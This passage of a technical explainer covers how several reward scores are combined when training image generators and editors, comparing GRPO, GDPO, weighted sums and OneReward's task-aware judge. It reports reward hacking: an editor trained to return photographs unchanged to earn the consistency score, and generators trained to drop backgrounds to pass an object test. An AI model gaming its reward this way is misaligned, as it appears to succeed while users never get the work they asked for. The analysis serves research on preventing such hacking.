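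Separate models are also easier to repair. If the Qwen-Image face scorer turned out to ignore changes in a person's age, the team could retrain it without touching the model that checks instructions. Retraining a shared judge to fix the same fault might alter its scores on other criteria. But replacing even a separate scorer might change which prompts the generator trains on. Before training, the Qwen-Image team generates several images from each prompt and keeps the prompt only if the images' combined scores differ enough, and a new scorer would change those differences.

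### Many questions, one set of fitted weights

One can also split the judgment very finely without training a model for each part. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, use one vision-language model to answer 61 yes-or-no questions about an image, such as whether its details are refined. A companion model for video answers 64. Annotators supplied about 5 million answers for training. The reward is a weighted count of the answers that came out "yes":

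$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x_i, \qquad x_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if answer } i \text{ is yes}\\ 0 & \text{if it is no}\end{cases}$$

The researchers used logistic regression to find the weights rather than setting them by hand. They took 44,000 pairs of images for which people had already chosen a favourite, and found the weights that best predict those choices. The fit uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so any question with the same answer for both images cancels out.

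Suppose the answers for the two violinists differ on only two questions, "is the lighting good?", which favours A, and "are the hands correct?", which favours B. If the fitted weights are 0.7 and 1.2, B leads by 0.5, and the model predicts that about 62% of people would choose it. The weights now come from how people traded off good lighting against correct hands, and a developer can read them. But they are averages over the people and prompts in the data, and the trade-off may well be different for a passport photo.

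For images, this detail added little accuracy. On one standard test, VisionReward predicted human choices 81.7% of the time, slightly below the best single-score model's 83.5%. On another, it scored 59.5%, and the next best model scored 57.6%. Its lead was much larger on six-second videos, at 72.1% against 62.5%.

Gong and colleagues object that the regression adds complexity, makes it harder to train the whole system in one go, and limits how well the method carries over to new settings. The complexity objection seems weak, since the regression fits only 61 numbers and takes little compute. The objection about new settings is stronger when one generator has several tasks. A question such as "does the masked area contain a new object?" should have a positive weight for most fills and a negative one for removals, so the two tasks cannot share one set of weights. Fitting three tasks separately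 would require 183 weights and a set of human choices for each task, and the developer would have to repeat the fit whenever the questions or the underlying model changed.

Answering many questions also takes time. Cai and colleagues reduce that time by using detailed checklists only while training their reward model. For each editing request, a language model writes a checklist of specific things to verify. They then use a version of the reward model that sees the completed checklist to train a version that doesn't. The finished model produces its four scores in about 10 tokens, the small units of text that a language model writes. On one benchmark it agreed with human choices 72.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for a version that wrote out a checklist and its reasoning in about 700 tokens. The weights on the four scores are still set by hand.

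### When the background decides the score

Adding reward models does little to fix another weakness of scoring edited images. Gong and colleagues point out that a single score for a whole image can depend mostly on the background, which the edit should leave unchanged.

Suppose a mask covers a fraction $a$ of the picture, and a scorer in effect averages the quality $b$ of the background and the quality $e$ of the edit by area:

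$$s = (1-a)\,b + a\,e$$

Suppose a scorer averages quality over the whole picture, the mask covers 10% of it, and the background scores 0.9. A good removal that scores 0.9 inside the mask gets a total of 0.90, and a bad one that scores 0.1 gets 0.82. In GRPO an identical background cancels out, but the remaining difference is only 0.08. If the scorer's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each image, it will rank the bad removal first about 29% of the time. With the same error, a scorer restricted to the masked area would give a difference of 0.8 and almost never get the order wrong. Real scorers don't average quality this exactly, but a small edit can likewise have too little effect on their scores to be ranked reliably.

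Scoring only the area inside the mask is not enough, because a patch of wall can be flawless and still not match the wall around it. In *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026), the reward model marks and scores each edited region, and also scores how well the background is preserved. If the instruction is to recolour a skirt, add a dog and remove a person, training compares the dog in one output with the dog in the others and applies the resulting advantage only to that part of the picture. It also mixes in an advantage for the whole image so that the parts fit together. Small regions get more weight than their share of the area, so an edit covering a tenth of the picture gets about 18% of the weight.

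The team compared this with ordinary GRPO, using the same reward model and training data. On a general editing benchmark, the editor OmniGen2 scored 6.42 before training, 6.99 after training on whole-image scores and 7.29 after training on regional ones. The corresponding scores for a second editor were 6.58, 6.73 and 6.80. Since the reward model was the same, the extra gain came from applying its judgments to the right parts of the picture, which nine separate models that each scored the whole image would not have done.

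## What is lost when several scores are added into one?

GRPO and ReFL both need a single number for every picture. When a picture has several scores, developers usually combine them in a weighted sum. With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the total for picture $x$ under condition $c$ is

$$R(x,c)=\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,r_k(x,c)$$

The weights work like exchange rates. If structure has a weight of 2 and aesthetics a weight of 1, two extra points of aesthetics make up for one lost point of structure. The sum takes little compute and always gives a ranking. But the real exchange rates often differ from the ones the developer chose, and the total does not show how a picture scored on each criterion.

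### Spread acts as a second weight

GRPO turns these totals into advantages. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group, and $A_k$ the advantage that this reward would give on its own. The advantage from the total is then

$$A=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k\,A_k}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the totals. The effective weight of a reward is therefore $w_k\sigma_k$, not $w_k$. This is why an object detector's widely spread scores outweigh those from HPS, the predictor of human preference, when the two are simply added. Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSlider*, call rewards like the detector's "loud".

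A score influences training only through its spread among pictures generated for the same prompt. A score that ranges from 0 to 100 across the dataset has no influence on a prompt for which every picture gets 80. The spread can also change during training. Once nearly all pictures contain the right objects, the detector's scores hardly vary, so the other rewards dominate even though the weights in the sum haven't changed.

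*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four outputs and three rewards. The first two rewards are almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and the third is nearly unrelated to them. The third reward alone accounts for 91.1% of the variance of the total, because its standard deviation is about nine times that of either of the others.

They also point out that the denominator depends on how the rewards move together. With the weights already multiplied into the rewards, and $\rho_{kl}$ as the correlation between two of them,

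$$\sigma_R^2=\sum_k \sigma_k^2+2\sum_{k<l}\sigma_k\,\sigma_l\,\rho_{kl}$$

When rewards conflict, $\rho_{kl}$ is negative, so the totals lie close together and $\sigma_R$, which GRPO divides by, is small. For example, if two pictures score (1, 0) and (0, 0.9) on two equally weighted criteria, their totals are 1 and 0.9. GRPO still pushes the first up and the second down as hard as if the first had scored higher on both criteria. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) warn in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* that dividing by such a small number can turn noise in the scores into very large updates.

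### Different results, same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that adding scores loses information. Suppose a task has two rewards, each either 0 or 1, and the model produces two outputs per prompt. On one prompt, one output satisfies both criteria and the other satisfies neither, so the totals are 2 and 0. On another prompt, one output satisfies a single criterion and the other satisfies neither, so the totals are 1 and 0. Satisfying both criteria is clearly a bigger success than satisfying one, but GRPO gives advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 on both prompts. The figure is 0.71 rather than 1 because the team uses the sample standard deviation. With only two outputs, dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about the size of the gap between their totals.

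Larger groups keep some of that information, but GRPO still cannot distinguish two outputs with the same weighted sum, however different their separate scores. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, includes a proof of this. *MARBLE* (2026) similarly argues that in training image generators, a summed score hides which rewards a given picture is informative about.

The NVIDIA team's remedy is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO. It changes the order of the steps:

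1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation. This gives an advantage $A_k$ for every reward.
2. Add these advantages, with weights if desired: $S=\sum_k w_k A_k$.
3. Subtract the average of $S$ over the whole batch, meaning all outputs for all prompts in the update, and divide by the batch's standard deviation.

The first step puts all rewards in the same units. The third step keeps updates from growing as a developer adds rewards. It applies the same two numbers to every prompt, so it preserves the differences between prompts that GRPO erases.

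| Criteria met by the two outputs | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO, before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One; neither | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Both; neither | 2, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1.41, −1.41 |
| Both; one | 2, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Only the first; only the second | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A simpler fix would be to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as some language-model developers already do for other reasons. This also separates the first two rows, giving them advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. But rewards that vary more still have more influence on the total, and the method did badly when the team tried it.

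### Does GDPO work?

The NVIDIA experiments all used language models. In the first, models learned to call external software tools. One reward, either 0 or 1, checked the format of the answer, and another, from −3 to 3, compared the tool calls with the correct ones. Over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.81% accuracy and 80.66% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.18% and 76.33% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model gained less, going from 39.20% to 40.87% in accuracy and from 81.64% to 82.23% in format. Without the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model reached 29.26% accuracy and never learned the format.

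The second experiment trained models on two competing goals, solving mathematics problems and keeping answers under 4,000 tokens. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of problems from AIME, a difficult competition, and exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time. GRPO cut the overlong answers to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO cut them to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage in AIME accuracy was smaller (53.1% against 50.2%), and GRPO was slightly more accurate on two easier tests. In a third experiment, on programming with three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO led to fewer bugs and overlong answers.

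Later comparisons by other groups are mixed. Chen and colleagues found GDPO about 2% more accurate than GRPO on questions about images. Hu and colleagues trained models of four sizes to write code with seven rewards, and the two methods scored almost the same at three of the sizes. At the largest size, GDPO averaged 48.88% and GRPO 47.28%.

The worst result comes from *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which also rewarded correct mathematics and short answers. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 25.78% to 38.99% with the plain weighted sum but fell to 13.41% with GDPO. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with 46.26% for the sum and 14.69% for GDPO. Nearly all the GDPO answers were short enough, so training had apparently satisfied the easy length reward at the expense of the harder one for correctness. On tool use, however, GDPO was slightly more accurate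 than the sum for both models tested.

Jiang and colleagues also tried normalising each reward without the final batch step. In mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.75%, about the same as with the weighted sum, which suggests that the batch step caused the collapse. But on tool use, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.25% without the step, below its starting point of 47.83%, and 60.13% with full GDPO. The NVIDIA team had also seen occasional failures without the batch step. The step's effect therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and settings, so GDPO is not necessarily a safe default.

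Both groups propose alternatives that did better than GDPO in their own tests. Hu and colleagues divide the centred total by a number computed from the correlations between rewards. Jiang and colleagues divide it by $\sum_k w_k\sigma_k$, although they present their method as a new way of weighting the separate advantages. Both leave the numerator unchanged, so they rank the outputs in a group exactly as the plain weighted sum does, and a reward with a large spread keeps its influence on that ranking. When rewards conflict, the negative correlation makes Hu's denominator smaller if the spreads are held fixed, but doesn't change Jiang's. If both methods do improve on GDPO, restoring lost distinctions may matter less than choosing the right update size for each prompt.

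### A tie that normalising cannot break

The last row of the table shows a true conflict, in which one output meets only the first criterion and the other meets only the second. GDPO gives the first output advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, and the second −0.71 and 0.71. Each pair adds up to zero, so training makes no change even though the outputs differ clearly on each criterion.

Liu and colleagues give a three-output example with the same problem. The first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. They say GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward separately. The advantages are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second. But these cancel when GDPO adds them at equal weights.

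The developer could break the tie by giving the more important criterion a larger weight. In larger groups, GDPO often breaks ties even when the weights are equal. Suppose a generator makes four pictures of a violinist. One has good light but bad hands, two have correct hands but bad light, and one has neither. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO treats the first three alike. GDPO gives 0.63 to the picture with good light, 0.37 to each picture with correct hands, and −1.37 to the last. The picture with good light scores highest because good light was rarer in this group. If the next group had two well-lit pictures and one with correct hands, the one with correct hands would score highest.

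*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes GDPO as another form of implicit weighting, in which conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other. The developer no longer has to worry about the scores' units, but the composition of each group now determines how much one score counts relative to another.

Normalising also discards the sizes of the differences. In a group containing only the two earlier violinists, GDPO would score them equally, although A's lead on aesthetics was twice B's lead on structure. They would still tie if B's lead were a hundredth of a point. If a reward barely varies within a group, dividing by its spread can magnify random error.

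Researchers disagree about whether a reward with little spread is more likely to be noise or a useful signal. Jiang and colleagues want to suppress such rewards as noisy. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains AI agents for caregiving, considers it a strength of GDPO that a safety violation can produce a large advantage even when the safety score has little spread. But it notes that an answer with a violation can still have a positive total if its other scores are high enough. Any sum with fixed weights allows this, because a high enough value on one score can always offset a low value on another.

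### The editor that returned the photograph

Image editing offers a very easy way to exploit such a payment. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, trained an editor on two scores from their own reward model. Execution measured how accurately the editor had carried out the instruction, and consistency measured how well it had preserved everything else. Both ran from 0 to 1, and the first version of the reward gave them equal weight:

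$$R=0.5\,E+0.5\,C$$

The editor learned to return the photograph almost unchanged because doing nothing ($E=0$, $C=1$) gets a reward of 0.5, while a clumsy attempt at the edit ($E=0.5$, $C=0.4$) gets 0.45.

A perfect edit would still earn the full 1.0, so the sum ranks the best result highest. But an editing model has to learn from the attempts it can make now, and many of those score lower than leaving the photograph unchanged. Normalisation would not obviously help, since both scores already have the same range. If a group contained only the unchanged photograph and the clumsy attempt, GDPO would rate them equally.

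Zhao and colleagues first raised the weight of execution to 0.6. Doing nothing then earns 0.4 and the attempt above earns 0.46, but a weaker attempt with $E=0.2$ and $C=0.6$ still earns only 0.36. They then changed the formula:

$$R_{\mathrm{CME}}=E\,(0.6+0.4\,C)$$

CME stands for Consistency-Modulated Execution. An extra point of consistency now adds $0.4E$ to the score, so consistency counts only to the extent that the editor has carried out the edit. The unchanged photograph scores 0, and the two attempts score 0.38 and about 0.17.

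The team trained the same editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, with each formula and tested each resulting model on two public benchmarks, where higher scores are better. The first three columns are from GEdit-Bench.

| Reward | Following the instruction | Image quality | Overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| $0.5E+0.5C$ | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
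| $0.6E+0.4C$ | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| $E(0.6+0.4C)$ | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

Training on either weighted sum made the editor worse than it was before. Image quality was highest for the editor that edited least, presumably because an untouched photograph has no editing flaws. All three trained editors were trained with the same reward model, so the differences come from the formulas used to combine its scores.

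Liu and colleagues used a stricter version of the same idea in their mathematics experiments. Their models maximised the length reward first because it was easier, and lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. They therefore paid the length reward only when the answer was also correct:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is short enough and correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

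With GDPO, this change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. Adjusting the weight of the length reward also had a more predictable effect after the change.

These formulas close a loophole by giving one criterion priority. This is reasonable when the second criterion is worthless without the first. For example, preserving the background is worthless if the edit doesn't make the change the user asked for. Priority is less helpful for the violinists, because neither good light nor correct hands is a precondition for the other. CME also still combines both criteria into a single number, so a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. A perfect edit that damages much of the background ($E=1$, $C=0.25$) scores 0.7, the same as a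 partial edit ($E=0.7$) that leaves the background intact.

### What the weights can reach

Even if the scores are accurate, have the same scale and leave no loophole, there may be reasonable compromises that no choice of weights can produce. This depends on whether one looks at single pictures or at averages over many.

Take three possible pictures for one prompt, with scores for aesthetics and structure:

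- A scores (1, 0).
- B scores (0, 1).
- C scores (0.45, 0.45).

None of the three is at least as good as another on both criteria, so all three are on the Pareto front. If aesthetics has a weight of $w$ and structure has a weight of $1-w$, A earns $w$, B earns $1-w$ and C always earns 0.45. Since either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, C never has the highest total. On a graph, C lies below the straight line from A to B, in what is called a concave part of the front. No weighted sum selects a point there.

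But a generator can make different pictures at different times. If it makes A half the time and B half the time, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both criteria. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove the general result for problems with finitely many states and actions. The average scores available to randomised policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Every Pareto-optimal randomised policy has the highest total for some choice of positive weights. If policies must always act the same way in the same situation, a Pareto-optimal policy may not have the highest total for any choice of positive weights, as with C.

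In principle, a weighted sum loses nothing if only average scores matter. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) says that, when random mixing is allowed, the solutions found with linear weights are enough to build all the others. But a person who asks for a picture of a violinist receives only one. With an even mix, half of the users would get beautiful light and ruined hands, and the other half would get correct hands in flat light. Many of them might prefer C to either picture.

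Even for averages, the weights give poor control. At $w=0.5$, A, B and every mixture of them earn 0.5, so the reward does not determine how often the generator should make each. At $w=0.51$, the best policy is to make A every time. Qiu and colleagues point out that this happens wherever the front is flat, because many compromises share the same weights. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) notes that, in practice, methods using linear weights tend to find only the corners.

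In real training the jump is more gradual, because most methods also penalise drift from the reference model. The best policy then gives each picture a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times $e^{R/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If all three pictures start out equally likely and the weights are equal, C's share falls from 23% at $\beta=0.1$ to about 4% at $\beta=0.02$, but C does not disappear as the penalty weakens.

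Golan and colleagues saw something like these jumps in a real image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, which they trained on rewards for photorealism and for looking like a sketch. When they trained separate models with different fixed weights, the models collapsed towards the dominant reward, and all but two were beaten on both rewards by another model in the set. In a second comparison, the generator received the desired weights as an input. A request for an equal mixture still gave nearly photorealistic pictures when training had summed the scores first, but gave a real blend when training had normalised each reward and given it its own loss. The theory may explain part of this, since a half-sketched photograph may score poorly on both rewards, but differences in scale between the rewards could also have contributed.

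Qiu and colleagues favour Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best possible scores. If it is applied to single pictures with equal weights, it selects C, whose largest shortfall is 0.55, over A and B, which each fall short by 1 on one criterion. Golan and colleagues tried a version of it on their generator, but the results still jumped from one style to the other. They suspect that training becomes discontinuous because the formula depends on whichever reward is currently worst.

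### A second reward can also help

Adding rewards together is sometimes better than using one alone. Liang, Zhang and Yang (*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, 2026) trained a generator on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the requested objects with the right number, colour and position. With that reward alone, the generator soon produced the right objects in simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. Adding HPS as a second reward brought back richer scenes and more natural compositions, because taking a shortcut on GenEval now lowered the HPS score.

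The second reward made the hacking milder and delayed it, but with enough training the shortcuts could still dominate. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early. They also tried the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty slowed training, but once the model reached the same reward, its pictures had much the same faults as without the penalty. Their evidence for these patterns is mainly a comparison of sample pictures.

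This protection can come with lower scores on the individual rewards. With GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.962 on GenEval when trained on that reward alone, but 0.771 when trained on GenEval, HPS and a measure of match to the prompt together. Its HPS score also fell, from 0.360 to 0.339. Conflict between the rewards may not explain all of these drops, because joint training divided the prompts equally among the three rewards, leaving fewer for each. With the researchers' own method, which predicts each reward separately during training, GenEval fell only from 0.976 to 0.924, though HPS fell further than with GRPO.

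A second reward helps only against faults it can detect. HPS apparently detects a missing background, but combining HPS with an object detector did not prevent the malformed bodies that Hong and colleagues found. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the model exploited the second reward itself.

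## Can one judge serve every task if it is told what to assess?

A reward model that isn't given the task has to average the vase's value over fills and removals. OneReward, which ByteDance released in August 2025, uses a judge that compares two pictures at a time and is given the task and one criterion for each comparison. Gong and colleagues used this judge to train Seedream 3.0 Fill, a single generator for fills, extensions and removals.

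### Labels that can disagree

For each condition, annotators see the source image, the mask, the prompt and four candidate pictures. They pick the best and worst candidates separately for each of the task's criteria. Fills and extensions have four criteria, and removals have one. Each best-and-worst pair becomes a training example for its criterion, so one set of four fills can give four examples.

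Because the picks are independent, the same picture can win on one criterion and lose on another. In one of the team's examples, a picture matches the text best of the four but is the least consistent. The two violinists could be labeled this way, with A winning on aesthetics and B on structure. In DPO those labels cancelled because both had to fit a single ranking, but here the judge can learn both because each applies to a separate criterion.

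The method discards some information. Knowing the best and worst of four pictures tells us which picture is better in five of the six possible pairs, but the training data keep only one of those pairs. The labels also don't record whether the best picture was any good, so the judge learns which pictures are better than others but not which are acceptable. If all four attempts to remove the lamp leave part of it behind, the one that leaves the least is still labeled the best.

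### The judge

The judge started as Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and the team trained it further on these labels. The query $q$ names the task and the criterion, and asks whether the first picture is better than the second. The judge answers "yes" or "no". If $x^w$ is the winner and $x^l$ the loser, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log P_\phi(\text{yes}\mid x^w,x^l,q)+\log P_\phi(\text{no}\mid x^l,x^w,q)\Big]$$

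The loss includes each pair in both orders, which penalises a judge that favours whichever picture comes first. Suppose such a judge gives "yes" a probability of 90% in either order. The first term is then 0.11 and the second 2.30, for an average of 1.20, compared with 0.69 for random guessing.

On test pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, the judge picked the human winner this often:

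| Criterion | Fill | Extension | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the text | 83.77% | 80.36% | – |
| Consistency | 74.23% | 72.50% | – |
| Structure | 74.63% | 74.29% | – |
| Aesthetics | 72.10% | 71.10% | – |
| Removal quality | – | – | 84.93% |

Gong and colleagues think how well an image matches its text is easier to judge because vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text. That doesn't explain the high figure for removal, but a lamp that should have been removed is presumably easier to spot than a slightly weaker composition.

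These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the judge performs. If the test pairs came from the same labelling process, each one compares the best of four pictures with the worst. During reinforcement learning, the judge often has to compare pictures much closer in quality.

The judge sees the two pictures and the query, but not the source photograph or the mask. It can still locate the edit by looking for where the pictures differ, since they should match outside the mask. This comparison also makes a large unchanged background matter less than it does for a single overall score. But the judge can't check which object the user wanted removed. If one picture still contains the lamp and the other has a new vase in its place, the judge can't tell from its inputs which object was there originally.

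### One round of training

The generator learns from the judge through a version of ReFL. Each round has five steps:

1. Choose a task (fill half the time, extension a quarter of the time and removal a quarter of the time) and draw a condition from that task's data.
2. Have the frozen reference model make a complete picture.
3. Have the policy start from different noise under the same condition, denoise to a randomly chosen step and predict the finished picture from there.
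4. For each of the task's criteria, ask the judge whether the policy's picture is better than the reference picture. The probability of "yes" is the reward.
5. Turn each reward into a loss, average the losses over the criteria, and backpropagate through the judge and the policy's last prediction.

For criterion $e$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{J}_e=\max\big(0,\;\lambda-P_\phi(\text{yes}\mid x_\theta,x_{\mathrm{ref}},q_e)\big)$$

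where $x_\theta$ is the policy's picture and $x_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference picture. The cap $\lambda$ is there to limit reward hacking. Once the probability of "yes" reaches $\lambda$, the loss is zero and the criterion stops pushing on the policy.

The printed algorithm has the wrong sign. It updates the policy by gradient *ascent* on $\mathcal{J}_e$, which would raise the loss and teach the generator to make pictures worse than the reference. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the stated aim is to maximise the reward and the team's reward curves go up. Subtracting the gradient instead would correct the pseudocode.

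The cap also affects how the criteria trade off. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the policy's picture scores 0.95 for aesthetics and 0.40 for structure, better lighting no longer raises the reward, but better hands still do. With a plain average, a further gain in aesthetics could have offset a loss in structure.

The effect is less welcome at the other end of the scale. If "yes" and "no" are the only likely answers, the probability $P$ of "yes" is a sigmoid of the judge's underlying score, with slope $P(1-P)$. This slope is 0.25 at $P=0.5$ but only about 0.05 at $P=0.05$. A criterion on which the policy is far behind the reference therefore gets about a fifth as much training signal as one on which the two are level, though most developers would want it to get more.

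### A reference that moves

The basic method keeps three copies of the generator: the policy, the frozen reference and a running average of the policy's parameters, which changes more smoothly than the policy does. In a second version, Gong and colleagues drop the frozen copy and use the running average as the reference:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\tau\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+(1-\tau)\,\pi_\theta$$

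With $\tau=0.999$, for example, the reference would take about 700 updates to close half the gap to a policy that had stopped changing.

A moving reference saves memory, and it keeps the comparisons hard because it improves along with the policy. An improving policy eventually beats a frozen reference almost every time. The team worries that these easy wins encourage reward hacking, and many of them would be above the cap and provide no training signal.

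The moving version has no fixed point of comparison. A score of 0.9 against the frozen copy means that the picture is probably better than what the original model would have made, while the same score against the running average means only that it is probably better than what recent versions of the policy would have made. If the judge slightly favoured saturated colours, each small increase in saturation could count as an improvement, and no comparison would show the total change. The loss has no separate penalty for such drift. Gong and colleagues call the moving version highly competitive, based on sample pictures.

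### What the raters found

The 40 raters whose verdicts on FLUX Fill [pro] appeared earlier also rated Seedream 3.0 Fill. The share of usable pictures was:

| Task | Seedream 3.0 Fill | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fill | 69.04% | 52.11% (Higgsfield) |
| Extension with a prompt | 64.72% | 63.13% (Ideogram) |
| Extension without a prompt | 87.54% | 73.71% (Ideogram) |
| Removal | 82.22% | 73.98% (Adobe Photoshop) |

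The lead on extension with a prompt is too small to mean much with 100 test images. The leads on fill and removal are more interesting because they show that one generator can be good at both drawing objects and leaving them out, even without separate supervised training on either task.

Seedream 3.0 Fill also had some weak points in the same ratings. On style consistency, it scored 3.76 out of 5 for fills, behind Ideogram (4.13) and Photoshop (3.83), and it came last on both kinds of extension. Its removals scored lowest of the four models for consistent texture, at 3.87, but highest for structure and removal quality.

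A possible reason is that training never rewarded style or texture specifically. The judge had one question about consistency, while the raters scored style and texture separately. For removals, it had a question about removal quality but none about consistency. However, Gong and colleagues don't report the same scores for the generator before reinforcement learning, so these weaknesses may predate it. They acknowledge the problem with style and propose more detailed labels.

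Comparisons with rival products are a weak test of the judge, because the products also differ in their generators and training data. Comparing Seedream 3.0 with and without OneReward training is a better test, and raters favoured the trained version more often in every task. This is reasonable evidence that training on all the tasks together improved performance on each one.

### How much of this comes from naming the task?

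Telling the judge which task it is assessing removes the conflict between tasks from the reward. The judge can give the vase a high probability of beating the wall when the task is a fill, and a low probability when the task is a removal.

But for fills and removals, the task name is nearly redundant. "Removal quality" is the only criterion for removals and applies to no other task, so it already identifies the task. The task name adds information only where two tasks share a criterion, and in OneReward only fills and extensions do. Their standards for structure or beauty are probably similar, and the judge's accuracy on each shared criterion differs by less than four points between the two tasks. So OneReward shows that one judge can learn several differently named standards, but it doesn't really test whether a judge can apply the *same* named criterion in opposite ways for different tasks.

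Within a task, the criteria still end up in an average. Suppose the policy makes violinist A, with the beautiful light and six fingers, and the reference model makes violinist B. If A's two-point lead on aesthetics and one-point deficit on structure go through the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge's answers are 0.88 and 0.27. If the pictures tie on the other two criteria, the average is

$$\frac{0.88+0.27+0.5+0.5}{4}\approx 0.54$$

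and A comes out slightly ahead, as it did in the plain sum.

However, the average does less harm here than it would in GRPO or DPO. Those methods raise or lower the probability of the whole picture, including flaws such as an extra finger. OneReward backpropagates each answer separately, so the answer on structure can push towards a normal hand while the answer on aesthetics pushes towards better light. The two conflict only when the same change helps one criterion and hurts the other. The result then depends on the equal weights, the cap and the slope of the sigmoid.

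The criteria are weighted less equally across tasks than within them. Half of the training rounds are fills, and each fill criterion gets a quarter of the loss in its round, or 12.5% of the total. Each extension criterion gets about 6%. Removal quality gets 25% because it is the only criterion in its rounds. If the losses were of similar size, removal quality would count for twice as much as any single fill criterion. This extra weight may have helped the removals, independently of the shared judge.

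Gong and colleagues don't isolate the judge's contribution. They give no numerical comparison with separate reward models or with generators trained on one task at a time, and they don't train a judge on the same labels without the task name. They mention that reward curves fluctuate more in multi-task training than in single-task training, but don't say how the final results compare. The case for one judge over nine therefore rests on its lower cost and the quality of the final generator, which is much weaker evidence than showing that it gives equally good rewards.

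### The same judge on another generator

The team also applied the method to FLUX.1 Fill [dev], an open generator, and released the results, but removals went less well. Gong and colleagues write on the download page that "the improvement on removal is not obvious", and they attribute this to the original model's heavy supervised training in generating objects. For removals, they offer a small set of extra weights that users load on top of the shared model.

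This weakens the case for using one model for every task. The judge was told the task, and the generator received the fixed prompt "remove", but neither was enough to overcome the generator's strong tendency to draw things. A correct reward steers training in the right direction, but how much the generator improves also depends on its behavior before training.

An outside test on product photos, by Guo and colleagues, gave somewhat more favorable results. People accepted 67.4% of the released OneReward model's removals and 56.5% of FLUX Fill's. A text detector found no text in 90.1% of OneReward's masked areas and 72.3% of FLUX Fill's. Another FLUX-based inpainting model did about as well with people, at 68.6%, so OneReward improved on FLUX Fill but was not exceptional.

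GPT-4o also graded the pictures, passing 70.3% of OneReward's removals and 41.1% of FLUX Fill's, a gap of 29 points compared with 11 among human raters. One explanation is that training against a vision-language judge most improves the qualities that other vision-language models detect. A single comparison can't establish that, but it is a reason to prefer human ratings when a generator has been trained with an AI judge.

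### Describing the result instead of naming the task

A judge can also work without being told the task if someone first rewrites each request as a description of the image it should produce. In *UniGen-1.5*, Tian, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this for a 7-billion-parameter model that both generates and edits images. Their reward measures how well the output matches the description for both tasks.

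For plain generation, the text given to the scorer is the user's prompt. For an edit, a language model writes the text from a caption of the original picture and the editing instruction. This description can have at most 60 words and must make sense to someone who has never seen the original, so it can't use words such as "removed" and "now". "Remove the lamp" might become "a plain white wall", and "replace the lamp with a blue vase" might become "a blue vase in front of a plain white wall". A scorer with no information about the task should then rate the bare wall higher in the first case and the vase higher in the second.

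This approach is attractive because existing reward models for text-to-image generation can judge edits without new human labels. Tian and colleagues take the unweighted average of four models' scores: CLIP, which measures the similarity of an image and a text; HPS; UnifiedReward, a general vision-language judge; and a model that gives the probability that the image shows what the text describes. GRPO then compares eight outputs for each request.

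They also ran a comparison with single-task training, which the OneReward paper does not include. All the trained versions had the same number of training steps. GenEval and DPG-Bench test generation, and ImgEdit tests editing.

| Tasks in reinforcement learning | GenEval | DPG-Bench | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 84.19 | 3.93 |
| Generation only | 0.90 | 86.62 | 4.01 |
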